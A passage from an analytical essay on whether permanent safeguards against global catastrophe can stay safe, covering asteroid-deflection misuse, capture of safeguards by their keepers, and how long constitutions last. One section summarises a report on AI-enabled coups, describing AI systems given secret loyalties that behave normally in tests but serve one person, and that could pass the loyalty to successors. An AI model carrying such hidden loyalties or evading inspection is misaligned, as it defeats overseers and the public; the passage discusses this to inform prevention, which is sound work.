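where *T* is the number of years between the push and the predicted impact. With fifty years in hand the change is 0.7 millimetres per second. With ten years it is 3.5 millimetres per second, and with one year it is 3.5 centimetres per second. A late start therefore leaves less time to build the system and requires a stronger one.

Morrison (2005), in *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids*, expected the survey to give at least several decades of warning, because an asteroid normally flies past the Earth many times before it hits. Byers and Boley describe two exercises with less warning. In 2021, experts rehearsed the discovery of an asteroid six months before impact. They found that no mission could launch in time, and the exercise ended with a 100-metre asteroid striking central Europe. In a 2019 exercise with eight years of warning, space agencies launched six craft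 to ram the asteroid. Three reached it, but one of the collisions broke off a 60-metre fragment that hit New York. The participants had been unable to agree on sending a nuclear device as a backup.

Eight years was therefore long enough to build something, but too short to resolve so much disagreement. Governments that choose to wait could agree in advance on who would decide and what they would send. They could also build spacecraft that only inspect asteroids, which would be of little use to an attacker. Byers and Boley note that no such spacecraft is ready to launch.

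Another advantage of waiting is that the dangerous part of the safeguard exists only briefly. Suppose the chance of catastrophic misuse is 1% per century for as long as a deflection system exists. In the 500,000 years that nature takes to produce one civilisation-disrupting impact, a standing system would be catastrophically misused about fifty times. A system built when a threat is found and dismantled thirty years later would carry a 0.3% risk of such misuse.

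In practice people would build it more often than that. Sagan and Ostro estimated that an asteroid 200 metres across, large enough that it might affect the global climate, arrives about every 10,000 years. If people built a system for thirty years for each of these asteroids, the chance of catastrophic misuse over the whole 500,000 years would be about 14%. This is still far better than fifty expected catastrophes, but it depends on people taking the system apart afterwards.

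### Comets that arrive within months

The strategy of waiting works badly for long-period comets, which take more than 200 years, and often far longer, to orbit the Sun. They come from beyond the planets and from any direction, and astronomers have usually never seen them before. The comet NEOWISE was visible to the naked eye in July 2020, only four months after astronomers discovered it. It posed no threat, but astronomers might have no more warning of a comet on a collision course.

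Sagan and Ostro thought comets might account for as much as a quarter of the serious impact hazard, or about 1 in 20,000 per century on their figures. Morrison later estimated that comets make up 1% or less of the risk from objects around a kilometre across, but said they might make up tens of per cent of the risk from objects of ten kilometres or more, which could cause extinction.

Marks bases his argument on an object of that size. Astronomers would not detect it until it was about as close to the Sun as Jupiter, and it might then reach the Earth in less than a year. Building and testing an interceptor from scratch would take far longer, and only nuclear explosives could move or destroy something so big. He concludes that nuclear devices should be kept ready for launch, or even stationed in space. He expects no safer technology, because anything powerful enough to stop such an object could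 also be misused.

This last point supports Sagan and Ostro as much as it supports Marks. If every adequate defence is dangerous, waiting to build one won't make it safe, and one built now would be dangerous for as long as it stood. Marks cites an estimate of one in a million per century for an extinction-size impact. To be less dangerous than these impacts, a system kept only to prevent them would have to cause a disaster of the same size less than once in 100 million years. He could answer that human extinction is so much worse than the likely results of misuse that a higher rate of misuse is acceptable. How to weigh a safeguard's danger against a worse threat is a separate question. But he gives no estimate of misuse to compare with the one in a million, so his conclusion that complacency is the bigger risk is not much better supported than Sagan and Ostro's "probably".

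Sagan and Ostro thought a comet defence was beyond civilisation's means and would bring risks "still more unacceptable" than those of an asteroid defence. They hoped people would one day place detectors far from the Sun and spot comets much earlier, which would make defending against comets more like defending against asteroids. Until then, people who wait accept a small chance of an impact they could do nothing about.

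### Would anyone use an asteroid as a weapon?

Founders Pledge thinks Sagan and Ostro overrated the danger of misuse, because an asteroid would be a poor weapon for nearly any government. A large one would harm the attacker's own people and ruin the territory being fought over. The attacker would have to wait for a suitable rock, could use it only once, and could hardly hide it. Founders Pledge quotes analysts at RAND, an American research institute, who concluded that even a smaller asteroid would take months to arrive after the decision to use it, by which time the conflict might be over.

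Sagan and Ostro's argument, however, allowed for irrational leaders. They pointed out that Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany itself in 1945. Founders Pledge concedes that armed forces have pursued weapons of mass destruction with little military use, as the Soviet Union did with some biological weapons, and that a few groups, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, seem to have wanted to kill nearly everyone. It answers that such people would have easier options, particularly contagious diseases. This is a better argument than the one about military usefulness, because a deflection system does harm only to the extent that it adds to what dangerous people could already do, and anyone able to steer a large asteroid could probably build simpler weapons.

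The other main dispute is over aiming. Founders Pledge argues that an attacker has to hit one small planet, while a defender can send the asteroid almost anywhere else. Under Byers and Boley's rule, a defender has to move an asteroid by a little over one Earth radius to prevent a direct hit, and pushing too hard does no harm as long as the asteroid holds together. An attacker whose asteroid would pass at the distance of the Moon has to move it by about sixty Earth radii and get the push right to within about 2%. Aiming an asteroid at the Earth is therefore much harder than Sagan and Ostro suggested, except for asteroids that would pass much closer than the Moon.

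But their own method of deflection, which uses small explosions and a fresh measurement after each, would also let an attacker correct an asteroid's course towards the Earth. The more precisely a system can steer, the more useful it is to both defenders and attackers. A crude system that could knock an asteroid off course but not guide it would be safer to keep in place. A forum version of the Founders Pledge essay, *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* ("small solar system body" covers both asteroids and comets), considers hackers who seize control of a deflection mission. It similarly suggests that a system built only to push asteroids away might be unable to make one hit the Earth, even if attackers controlled it.

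Defenders could also deflect the asteroid a second time, which Founders Pledge thinks gives them a lasting advantage. This would work well if the attack took decades. If the asteroid were only months away, defenders would need their own system ready to launch, which is hard to reconcile with the advice to build nothing until a threat appears. A second deflection also requires several independent systems, because whoever misused a single system would control the only means of undoing the damage. But somebody could misuse each extra system too. Sagan and Ostro called the hope that many nations would keep one another in check "wildly unrealistic" in the politics of their day.

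### If people settle other planets

These reassurances mostly assume that everyone lives on Earth. In *Dark Skies*, a book Founders Pledge discusses, the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that asteroid attacks become more plausible once people have settled space. Miners might then move asteroids routinely, so the skill and equipment would be common. Attackers on Mars would not suffer the climate effects of an impact on Earth. Mars is also closer to the main asteroid belt and has weaker gravity, which would give its inhabitants a military advantage.

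Founders Pledge accepts that the risk may rise but doubts that asteroids would become the preferred weapon. It argues that defence would still be easier than attack, and that a society with that much energy could build beams that strike at the speed of light. It also sees no particular reason to expect Mars to unite against the whole Earth, since political divisions might run across both planets.

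A permanent safeguard could grow more dangerous while the threat it guards against stays the same. A system that is safe enough today, because hardly anyone could aim it or would want to, might not be safe enough in 500 years. But refusing to build it now would do little to protect later generations if miners developed the same technology anyway.

### The situation now

In 2023, Byers and Boley estimated that well over 90% of near-Earth asteroids a kilometre or more across had been catalogued, but only about 30% of those between 140 metres and a kilometre, which could devastate a region.

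Deflection was first tested in September 2022, when NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) crashed a spacecraft of roughly 500 kilograms into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 170 metres across that circles a larger one. The crash shortened Dimorphos's orbit of nearly twelve hours by about 33 minutes. Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits*, which returns to Sagan's dilemma after the test, reports that the European Space Agency planned to inspect the results in 2026 with a mission called Hera.

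DART changed the speed of Dimorphos by two to three millimetres per second. An asteroid 1.5 kilometres across would be about 700 times as heavy as Dimorphos, and making it miss Earth with ten years' warning would take something like a thousand such craft. DART therefore showed how to protect a city or a region, but it did not give anyone the power to save civilisation from an asteroid or to destroy it with one. At that scale the dilemma still concerns nuclear explosives, which a 2007 NASA report judged to be 10 to 100 times as effective as the alternatives, and which nobody has tried on an asteroid.

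The law on nuclear explosives in space is fairly close to what Sagan and Ostro recommended. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to station nuclear weapons in space. Lawyers disagree about whether a device meant for asteroids counts as a weapon, but the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids its members to set off any nuclear explosion in space. The United States and Russia are members, while China and France are not. Byers and Boley think the United Nations Security Council could authorise an explosion in an emergency, and that a government acting without its approval might plead necessity. Nuclear powers can still keep rockets and warheads on the ground, as they already do.

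International cooperation has advanced further on finding asteroids than on moving them. More than 40 observatories, agencies and amateur astronomers have joined the International Asteroid Warning Network, whose members must share what they find. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, which had 18 member agencies in 2023, would propose ways to deflect a threatening object. Governments would have to choose among them, but they haven't agreed on who would decide. Even well-meaning governments could be divided over the choice, because the predicted point of impact moves across the Earth's surface as a deflection proceeds, so a mission that failed halfway could destroy a country that had not been in danger before.

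Open Forum's *Planet wars* proposes giving a consortium of leading states the sole legal authority to map and divert asteroids. This would keep the technology away from private companies and might prevent rival governments from using it against one another. But if the consortium actually had the only system, and someone inside it directed an asteroid towards the Earth, nobody outside would be able to deflect it.

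## How can a permanent safeguard be captured?

A safeguard strong enough to restrain everyone gives its keepers power that can be used for other purposes, which makes stronger safeguards more attractive to seize. Officers who can find and intercept anybody preparing a weapon of mass destruction can also find and intercept anybody organising a strike or a rival party. Keepers who misused such power would be hard to stop, as would a consortium that misused the only means of moving asteroids.

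Someone then has to control the safeguard. Its keepers already do, so they need only change how they use it. Outsiders might take control by force, by winning an election, or by spending a generation filling its offices with their supporters.

Once a faction captures a permanent safeguard, the obstacles that keep people from removing the safeguard also protect the faction. If a faction captures an ordinary police force, a later government can dismiss the officers or disband the force, but the founders of a permanent safeguard try to rule out such remedies.

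Bostrom sees this danger in a world government. It would reduce competition between countries, which lets people see how other governments do things, and would create a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or a special interest captured that government, he writes, it could be "game over for political progress", because the new rulers might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Even if nobody seized it, he adds, its officials might drift away from the public interest because they would be further from ordinary people than national governments are.

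Bostrom has a similar worry about surveillance systems that governments build in advance and leave mostly switched off. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines cameras in every home that officials may activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect that rule for many years, but the cameras would be difficult to remove, and less scrupulous successors could misuse them. Bostrom calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism". He also says that building one carefully in calm times might lower the risk of tyranny, if frightened governments would otherwise throw one together during a crisis. Since tyranny is possible even without the safeguard, the risk it adds is the chance of tyranny with it minus the chance without it.

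### How likely is a lasting world tyranny?

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He defines a totalitarian government as one that tries to remake how people think and live, and uses terror to do it. Ordinary dictatorships demand less and have generally lasted longer.

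Caplan thinks the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century could have lasted much longer. Hitler fell because he started wars that his own generals thought too risky. The Soviet Union and China became milder after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors were unwilling to go on killing at the same rate. The successors had lost faith in the system, partly because senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Poverty did not force the change, since both governments were most secure while millions of people starved. A government can hide the comparison with freer countries by cutting itself off, as North Korea has, but then it falls behind its rivals and eventually can't defend itself. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals to fall behind and no freer country for its officials to see.

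He also gives estimates for several conditions.

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening under extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of countries does not fall in the next thousand years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

The last two figures differ by a factor of 250, partly by definition. A totalitarian world government can hardly exist alongside nearly 200 independent countries, and if it conquers them, the number of countries falls to one. The 25% is more informative if unification happens the way Caplan expects. In a note on his correspondence with Bostrom, he says that any world government will begin democratically, so the 25% is roughly the chance that a peaceful union later turns totalitarian. Bostrom had suggested that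 a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does, and that a country with a technological breakthrough might subjugate the rest. Caplan replied that nobody could keep such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough.

Even spread evenly over ten centuries, 25% comes to about 2.8% per century. That is three times the 0.9% at which the safeguard stopped being worth having in the earlier example, where the threat was 1% per century. The safeguard could still be worth having against a threat as large as Ord's one in six.

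Caplan thinks fear of other catastrophes makes totalitarianism more likely. Totalitarian movements have always claimed that the world faces a terrible evil which only great sacrifices can end, so the risk rises whenever a large movement believes something similar. Fear also encourages governments to unite. He imagines that countries tire of negotiating environmental treaties one at a time and set up a single agency with binding powers. Environmental rules affect most of the economy, so the agency would end up taking over many of the decisions national governments now make, and a political union might follow. He concedes that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity really is doomed without drastic action, but he replies that people have often exaggerated such dangers and that doing little has often turned out better than expected.

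A captured safeguard may also stop doing its original job. Caplan notes that people under totalitarian rule are afraid to report bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But such governments can act quickly on a danger they take seriously, as Stalin did when he made nuclear weapons the first priority of the Soviet economy. A totalitarian keeper might therefore fail to notice new threats, even if it is good at stopping the ones it expects.

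*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the risk at about 0.3% over roughly the next century. It multiplies a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that some leader or group then attempts it, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. The result is lower than Caplan's 5% mostly because his estimate covers ten centuries. If the risk is constant, his figure is equivalent to about 0.5% per century.

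The rest of the difference is hard to interpret, because 80,000 Hours also counts tyrannies that rule only a large part of the world. It estimates a low chance of success mainly because a would-be permanent dictator would have to solve difficult technical problems and the rest of the world would probably resist. The second reason is weaker in a world with a permanent safeguard, since a surveillance system or a global monopoly on force would make resistance harder.

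These figures are judgements. No totalitarian world government has ever existed, so nobody can measure how often one appears or how long it lasts. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain about all three of its inputs, and raising only the last one from 5% to 20% would raise the result to 1.25%. Caplan calls his own estimate guesswork. In a 2008 Econlib post, he wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility that campaigns against global warming or asteroids would end in totalitarianism.

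### Industries and their regulators

Milder kinds of capture are common enough to study. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. Governments have powers that companies lack, such as keeping competitors out of a market or fixing prices. Such a rule may be worth millions to each of a few companies but cost each customer only a few dollars, so the companies have good reason to organise and lobby, while the customers may never notice. Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits American states set in the 1930s for trucks, which competed with the railways. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and where railways carried freight so far that trucks were little threat.

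The theory applies easily to a safeguard. Suppose a world agency licenses laboratories that work with dangerous viruses. The largest companies can afford its inspections and their smaller competitors can't, so the largest have a reason to ask for stricter rules whether or not these make anyone safer. They would also offer the agency's staff well-paid jobs, and wouldn't need force to capture the agency.

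Later researchers have doubted that capture is as common as Stigler's theory suggests. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss argue that scholars have often claimed to find capture on thin evidence. A rule that helps an industry may also help the public, and an agency may favour large companies for innocent reasons. For example, a drug regulator might approve an established company's products faster because it already knows how reliable that company's research is. Carpenter and Moss want evidence that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended and caused this shift.

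They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which reduces the benefit of regulation without eliminating it. They think strong capture is much rarer than many economists have supposed, and that governments can limit capture through measures such as review by courts and official representation for consumers. They don't give a rate per decade or per century for the earlier formulas.

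Their conclusion is somewhat reassuring, because if most capture is weak, most captured safeguards would still be worth having. But courts, newspapers and legislatures can expose and correct ordinary regulators. An agency that nobody may abolish or reform would lack some of these checks, so the record of ordinary agencies probably understates its risk.

### Iran's Guardian Council

In Iran, the keepers of a safeguard enlarged their own powers. The 1979 constitution set up a twelve-member Guardian Council to make sure that new laws agreed with Islam and the constitution. The Supreme Leader chose six members, all clerics. Parliament elected the other six, all lawyers, from a list drawn up by the judiciary, whose head the Leader appointed.

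Article 99 of the constitution made the Council responsible for "supervising" elections. Another article required the Council to confirm that presidential candidates were suitable. The constitution gave no such instruction for parliamentary elections, and supervising them could have meant only checking that officials counted the votes honestly. But the Council also had the authority to interpret the constitution if nine of its twelve members agreed. In 1991 it announced that supervision covered every stage of an election, including the approval or rejection of candidates.

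The Council soon used this power to reject about a third of the candidates for the 1992 parliamentary election, including around forty sitting members, many of them from the faction that opposed the Council's allies. Parliament wrote the power into ordinary law in 1995. Reformers later won a majority and passed a bill to limit it, but every bill needed the Council's approval, and in 2003 the Council refused. Before the 2004 election, the Council barred more than 2,000 candidates, including about eighty sitting members.

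The usual ways to correct the Council all depended on the Council itself or on the Leader. Voters could elect a parliament to restrain the Council, but the Council decided who could run and could veto the laws parliament passed. No constitutional amendment could begin without the Leader. A separate assembly of clerics could dismiss the Leader, but the Council's clerics decided who could stand for that assembly.

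The Council's case shows that capture doesn't require a coup. The Council needed only a vague word, the right to decide what it meant, and a veto over anyone who disagreed. The founders of a permanent safeguard would probably give its keepers all three, because a rule that must last for centuries has to be somewhat vague, someone has to interpret it, and the keepers must be able to block attempts to weaken it. The comparison is imperfect, because the Council was never independent. The Leader has had influence over its membership since its founding, so it was arguably doing what its most powerful founders wanted. It was also guarding a system of government, not trying to prevent extinction.

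### Capture at the founding

A group can also control a safeguard from its first day. A chapter on nanotechnology in Bostrom and Cirkovic's book describes how this might happen with machines that can cheaply build almost anything, including weapons, from molecules. The first country to master them would have a strong reason to take them away from everyone else. It could truthfully say it was preventing an arms race, and it would own the system that enforced the ban.

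The problem is more serious for an institution that AI systems run or enforce. Human rulers need soldiers to fire and clerks to process arrests, and coups have failed because enough of these people refused. If AI systems did this work, whoever wrote their instructions would not need anyone else's consent. 80,000 Hours adds that such a system could outlive a dictator and continue pursuing his goals. It could keep many copies of itself, correct errors in them, and move to new hardware as old hardware wore out. This would remove the problem of succession, which Caplan thinks did the most to end totalitarian rule.

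*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, identifies three ways in which advanced AI could help a small group take power. The head of a government or company could openly replace officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone who helps to build the systems could give them a secret loyalty, so that they behave normally in tests but serve that person when it matters. Or a few people could have sole access to AI much better than anyone else's at tasks such as planning, persuasion and hacking. Secret loyalties are especially worrying in a permanent institution, because AI systems that help to design their successors could pass the loyalty on.

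Capture at the founding happens once or not at all, so this risk doesn't grow over time as it would with a hazard rate. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the founders of a safeguard have secretly kept control of it. The chance of surviving to any later date is then multiplied by 0.95, so the 67% chance of lasting 100 centuries in the first example becomes about 64%. But if the instructions can't be changed, nobody can repair the damage after discovering it.

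The Forethought report recommends that developers and governments agree on rules that forbid AI systems from helping with a coup, and that they publish the principles their systems follow. Independent experts would inspect the systems for hidden loyalties. Several groups would have access to the most capable AI, and armed forces would avoid relying on a single supplier. These steps are easier to take before the institution has any power. The inspections depend on inspectors being able to find a loyalty that a skilled developer has tried to hide, and on the people under inspection not being able to choose the inspectors. A cautious founder might therefore want to keep the instructions open to correction for a long time, which means giving up permanence at least at first.

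### Could surveillance create the attackers it looks for?

Bostrom's argument for surveillance depends on what he calls the apocalyptic residual, the few people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that the size of this group is not fixed, because experiences can turn people into members. He proposes that living under totalitarian rule is one of the most important of these experiences.

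Ćirković takes the name of the effect from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and is then sent to a labour brigade. She later receives a message from a distant planet warning her not to reply. She has come to despise humanity, so she replies and invites an invasion. Ćirković fears that surveillance could set off a similar process in real life. Stricter policing would make a society more oppressive, and oppression would lead more people to want to destroy it, which would seem to justify even stricter policing.

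He supports the idea with the novel and political theorists of totalitarianism, but he has no data on how many would-be mass murderers oppression has produced. Even in the novel, oppression accounts for only some of them, since Ye's main collaborator is an American motivated by radical environmentalism.

As a rough calculation, suppose a surveillance system stops nine out of ten attackers and so reduces a threat of 1% per century to 0.1%. If it also doubles the number of people who want to attack, the remaining threat is 0.2%. The benefit would disappear only if the number of such people grew tenfold. Provoking more attackers therefore matters less for a system that catches nearly everyone, as long as the system keeps working. If it collapses after doubling their number, the threat is 2% per century instead of the original 1%, at least until the anger it caused fades.

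Ćirković proposes working against totalitarian movements and drawing people back from extreme views before they act. He suggests that people who hate a tyranny may be easier to persuade than other extremists, because their hatred often began as a moral objection. He admits that this might not reduce the number of attackers to zero, which Bostrom's worst cases would require, and that something like Bostrom's surveillance system might be necessary anyway if the world is unlucky enough.

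He also proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, so that people can see which lines of research lead to dangerous inventions and avoid them. That would reduce the need to watch everybody. But the map would also guide attackers, and the officials who decided which research to forbid would hold another power worth capturing.

### Narrow powers, materials and divided control

A safeguard with less power is less attractive to anyone who might want to capture it. Bostrom says his argument supports only certain powers. The police would need to be able to stop acts that nearly everybody strongly condemns, and a global institution would need to settle only disputes that could devastate civilisation. It would not have to run schools or set taxes. But equipment built for a narrow mandate can have much wider uses. A network of cameras that can recognise an unfamiliar weapon can recognise almost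 anything else. Keepers can also widen the mandate itself if they are the ones who interpret it, as the Guardian Council shows.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has suggested monitoring dangerous materials instead of people. This removes much of the temptation to misuse the monitoring, because an inspector who knows where all the world's plutonium is can't use that knowledge to find dissidents. The approach suits real nuclear weapons but not the bomb Bostrom imagines, which is made from glass and a battery, because those ingredients are everywhere.

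Biology is an intermediate case. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines. That would involve far less surveillance than putting a camera around everyone's neck, but it would give those companies a legal monopoly, which Stigler would expect them to lobby for.

Caplan would rather keep power divided between countries. Governments that compete have to treat people reasonably well or lose them, and people can compare the results of different policies. He also recommends teaching the history of totalitarianism, and leaving new technologies to individuals while watching governments closely. But competition between governments also produces arms races, and the main purpose of the world governance system that Jebari and Adler describe is to end them.

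The political scientist Deudney rejects a world state that would gather all the most destructive weapons in one place. As a compromise, he proposes that countries put these weapons under joint controls, which would slow down any use of them and require several separate authorities to agree to it. Bostrom proposes a similar arrangement for surveillance, in which several independent groups would have to give permission before the system could operate, and officials would see only the information they needed.

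Divided control works better when people can repair it. Suppose each authority has an independent 10% chance of being captured each century. The table shows the chance that captors control the whole safeguard at some point within ten centuries.

| Who must agree | If people restore captured authorities every century | If captured authorities stay captured |
|---|---|---|
| One authority alone | 65% | 65% |
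| Any three of five | 8% | 77% |
| All five | 0.01% | 12% |

The first row is the same in both columns because nobody can restore a single authority once it is captured. When three of five authorities must be captured, repair makes a large difference. Without repair, captured authorities accumulate until there are three, and the divided system ends up slightly worse than a single authority. Entrenchment can cause this problem if it stops people from replacing the members of a captured body.

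Requiring all five to agree protects best against capture, but it lets any one of them block action in an emergency. If each has a 2% chance of refusing or failing to respond, the safeguard fails to act almost 10% of the time. If only three of the five must agree, the chance of failure is about 1 in 13,000.

The table also assumes that the authorities are independent. If there is a 1% chance per century that one party or ideology takes over all five together, the chance of capture within ten centuries is at least about 10% under any of these rules. The Guardian Council's members, for example, formally came from two sources, but the Leader influenced both.

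Deudney believes that shared control of weapons would be stable, at least while Earth is the only political power. The system would still need a rule for what happens when one authority withdraws its consent altogether. If the withdrawal shuts the system down, any one authority can end the safeguard, so it isn't permanent. If the remaining authorities can keep the system running, captors who control enough of them can run it too.

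## Can a rule keep its meaning for centuries?

Even if nobody captures a safeguard, its rules can stop working. People can lose or alter the text, or keep it but come to read it differently. The world can also change until following the rules as they were meant no longer prevents the harm.

Suppose a rule forbids laboratories to make any virus that could kill most of humanity. A later edition might drop a word, or a legislature might add an exception. Officials might decide that "make" covers the virus itself but not a computer file with its complete genetic code. Or the text and its interpretation might stay the same while somebody invents a deadly self-copying machine, which the rule wouldn't cover because the machine isn't a virus.

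A good archive preserves a rule's text but doesn't affect how people read it. Strict keepers can stop the reading from shifting, which would corrupt the rule. But once the machine exists, the same strictness would lead them to refuse to stretch the word "virus" to cover it, and the safeguard would lapse even though no one had disobeyed it.

### How long constitutions last

National constitutions provide the best record of how written rules age, since there have been hundreds of them and their drafters usually hoped they would last. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) traces the constitutions of every independent state from 1789 to 2006. It counts a document as a constitution if it was called one or had an equivalent name such as "basic law", established itself as the highest law, or set up or suspended an executive or a legislature. A constitution's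 life began when it came into force and ended when another replaced it or a government formally suspended it. Changes made under its own amendment procedure, however large, did not end its life.

One version of *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* counts 792 constitutions, of which 518 had been replaced, 82 had been suspended, and 192 were still in force. It estimates that more than half of all constitutions last less than 20 years. Another version gives an average lifespan of 17 years, and the later book *The Endurance of National Constitutions* puts the median at 19 years. By 2014, only 14 of more than 900 constitutions had ever reached the age of 100, according to *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014).

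If half of all constitutions fail within 19 years and the yearly risk of failure never changes, the chance of lasting a century is about 2.6%, and the chance of lasting ten centuries is less than one in a quadrillion. The real risk probably falls with age, because weak constitutions fail early. In 2014, the four oldest constitutions still in force, those of the United States, Norway, the Netherlands and Belgium, were 183 to 225 years old, but nobody knows how a constitution fares after 500 years.

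These figures describe documents, but the founders of a safeguard care about its rule, which can outlive the document. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.53 between a new constitution and the one it replaced, so much of the old content usually carries over. The Dominican Republic had written 29 constitutions since 1844 and, by their account, stayed authoritarian throughout.

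A document can also remain in force after its rules have changed. Norway's constitution of 1814 gave the vote only to property owners and civil servants, and barred Jews from entering the country. Norwegians have since passed 316 amendments, in 67 separate years, and turned a monarchy with a constitution into a parliamentary democracy. The document counts as 200 years old, but a Norwegian of 1814 who wanted to preserve its rules on voting or religion would consider it a failure.

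### Why flexible constitutions last longer

Elkins and colleagues trace the end of most constitutions to a leader who wants more power than the constitution allows, often during a war or other crisis. The leader can obey the constitution, amend it, get a friendly interpretation of it, or discard it. Brazil's 1934 constitution would have stopped Getúlio Vargas from being re-elected in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and replaced it with one that let him stay in office.

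They found that constitutions with three features tend to last longer. The first is inclusion, which means that many citizens and groups took part in writing or approving the constitution and so have a reason to defend it. The second is specificity, because people can resist a violation together only if they agree on what counts as one. The third is flexibility, because people have less need to replace a constitution if they can amend it fairly easily or courts can reinterpret it. Ginsburg and Melton think flexibility did the most to keep Norway's constitution in force.

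This is a problem for anyone who wants a permanent safeguard, because entrenching a rule makes it less flexible. The evidence that flexible constitutions last longer isn't conclusive, though. Elkins and colleagues allowed for wars, changes of regime and other risks, but countries don't get their constitutions at random. People who trust one another may be more willing to write flexible constitutions and also less likely to overthrow them.

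The United States constitution is a large exception. It is the oldest of all, yet it is hard to amend, short on detail and the work of a small group. In *What Makes Constitutions Endure?* (2009), the same three scholars compare it to Jeanne Calment, the Frenchwoman who lived to 122 despite smoking, drinking port and eating two pounds of chocolate a week. The constitution may have survived because judges have adapted it to modern life by reinterpreting it. Elkins and colleagues treat amendment and reinterpretation as partial substitutes, so when one is difficult, the pressure for change moves to the other. Founders who make a safeguard's text impossible to amend may therefore make its meaning more likely to shift.

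Specific rules have a weakness too. Germany's constitution of 1871 devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and the telegraph. A safeguard written in the same detail would give its keepers less room to misread it, but would be less likely to cover a technology that nobody had imagined when it was written.

### Clauses that forbid amendment

Some constitutions have a few provisions that cannot be amended. Norway's constitution, an early example, required amendments to preserve its principles and "spirit". This did not prevent 316 amendments, because people have to interpret what that spirit is.

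The best-known modern example is Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law, adopted in 1949, four years after the end of Nazi rule. It bans amendments that would affect the division of the country into federal states, the states' part in making laws, or the principles of Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity, and Article 20 makes Germany a democratic, social and federal state under the rule of law. A two-thirds majority in each house of parliament can amend most of the Basic Law, but no majority can lawfully change what Article 79(3) protects.

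Article 79(3) doesn't list itself among the things it protects, so a parliament might try to repeal it and then abolish democracy by ordinary amendment. German lawyers generally reject this approach and read the article as protecting itself. Under another article, the Basic Law expires if the German people freely adopt a new constitution, and lawyers disagree about whether the protected principles would bind the new constitution too. So even a clause this strong depends on people reading it as its authors intended, and perhaps on nobody replacing the whole document.

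Later constitutions have copied the idea of unamendable provisions for various purposes. Tunisia's 2014 constitution had several, and Fiji's 2013 constitution makes its grants of legal immunity unamendable, which suggests that founders may also entrench provisions for their own benefit.

Courts in many countries now enforce such limits, in some cases even though no written clause sets them, by striking down amendments that contradict a constitution's basic principles. In 2010, for example, Colombia's constitutional court stopped a referendum that would have let President Álvaro Uribe run for a third term in a row. The usual justification is that the people delegated to parliament the power to amend the constitution but not to destroy it.

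A court that can strike down amendments for violating deeper principles might also use those principles against the original text. Landau, Dixon and Roznai (2019), in *From an unconstitutional constitutional amendment to an unconstitutional constitution?*, note that Germany's constitutional court raised this possibility in 1951, when it quoted with approval a Bavarian ruling that some principles are so basic that they bind even a constitution's framers. The court has never used the idea to strike down part of the Basic Law.

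### How Honduras lost its one-term limit

The supreme court of Honduras set aside a term limit that the constitution said could never be amended. The 1982 constitution allowed a president only one four-year term, with no return even after a gap. Article 374 barred any amendment to this limit. Under Article 239, any official who tried to change it would lose office and could not hold another for ten years. *The Honduran Supreme Court Renders Inapplicable Unamendable Constitutional Provisions* (Marsteintredet, 2015) reports that promoting re-election could also bring five to ten years in prison and the loss of citizenship.

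*Honduras* (Landau, 2015) describes how the limit first caused a crisis in 2009. President Manuel Zelaya wanted an assembly to write a new constitution. His opponents said he really wanted to remove the term limit, though he never admitted this. Courts ruled his plan illegal, but he went ahead with a non-binding vote on it, and his supporters broke into a military base to get the ballots. On 28 June soldiers forced him onto a plane to Costa Rica. Congress declared that Zelaya had lost his office by violating Article 239, and made its own president, Roberto Micheletti, head of state.

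The Honduran Congress had no written power to remove a president. Landau, who advised the country's truth commission on these events, concludes that both sides broke the constitution. Human rights abuses followed, foreign governments withdrew aid, and the Organization of American States suspended Honduras for two years.

In 2012 Congress removed four of the five judges in the supreme court's constitutional chamber after they voted to strike down a law on the police that the ruling National Party wanted. Congress had no written power to do this either, and gave itself one afterwards. Then a former president and fifteen National Party legislators asked the new chamber to rule against the term limit. It did so unanimously on 22 April 2015, declaring the limit, the ban on amending it and the penalties inapplicable.

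The judges argued that the provisions violated human rights such as freedom of speech and the voters' right to choose freely. They also said that Honduran democracy had outgrown the limit, and that making it unamendable might have helped cause the crisis of 2009. Landau finds the legal reasoning very weak. The type of case the judges were hearing could challenge laws, treaties and amendments, but the term limit was part of the original constitution. Honduras went from one of the strictest term limits in the world to none, and the sitting president, Juan Orlando Hernández, ran again in 2017 and won a disputed election.

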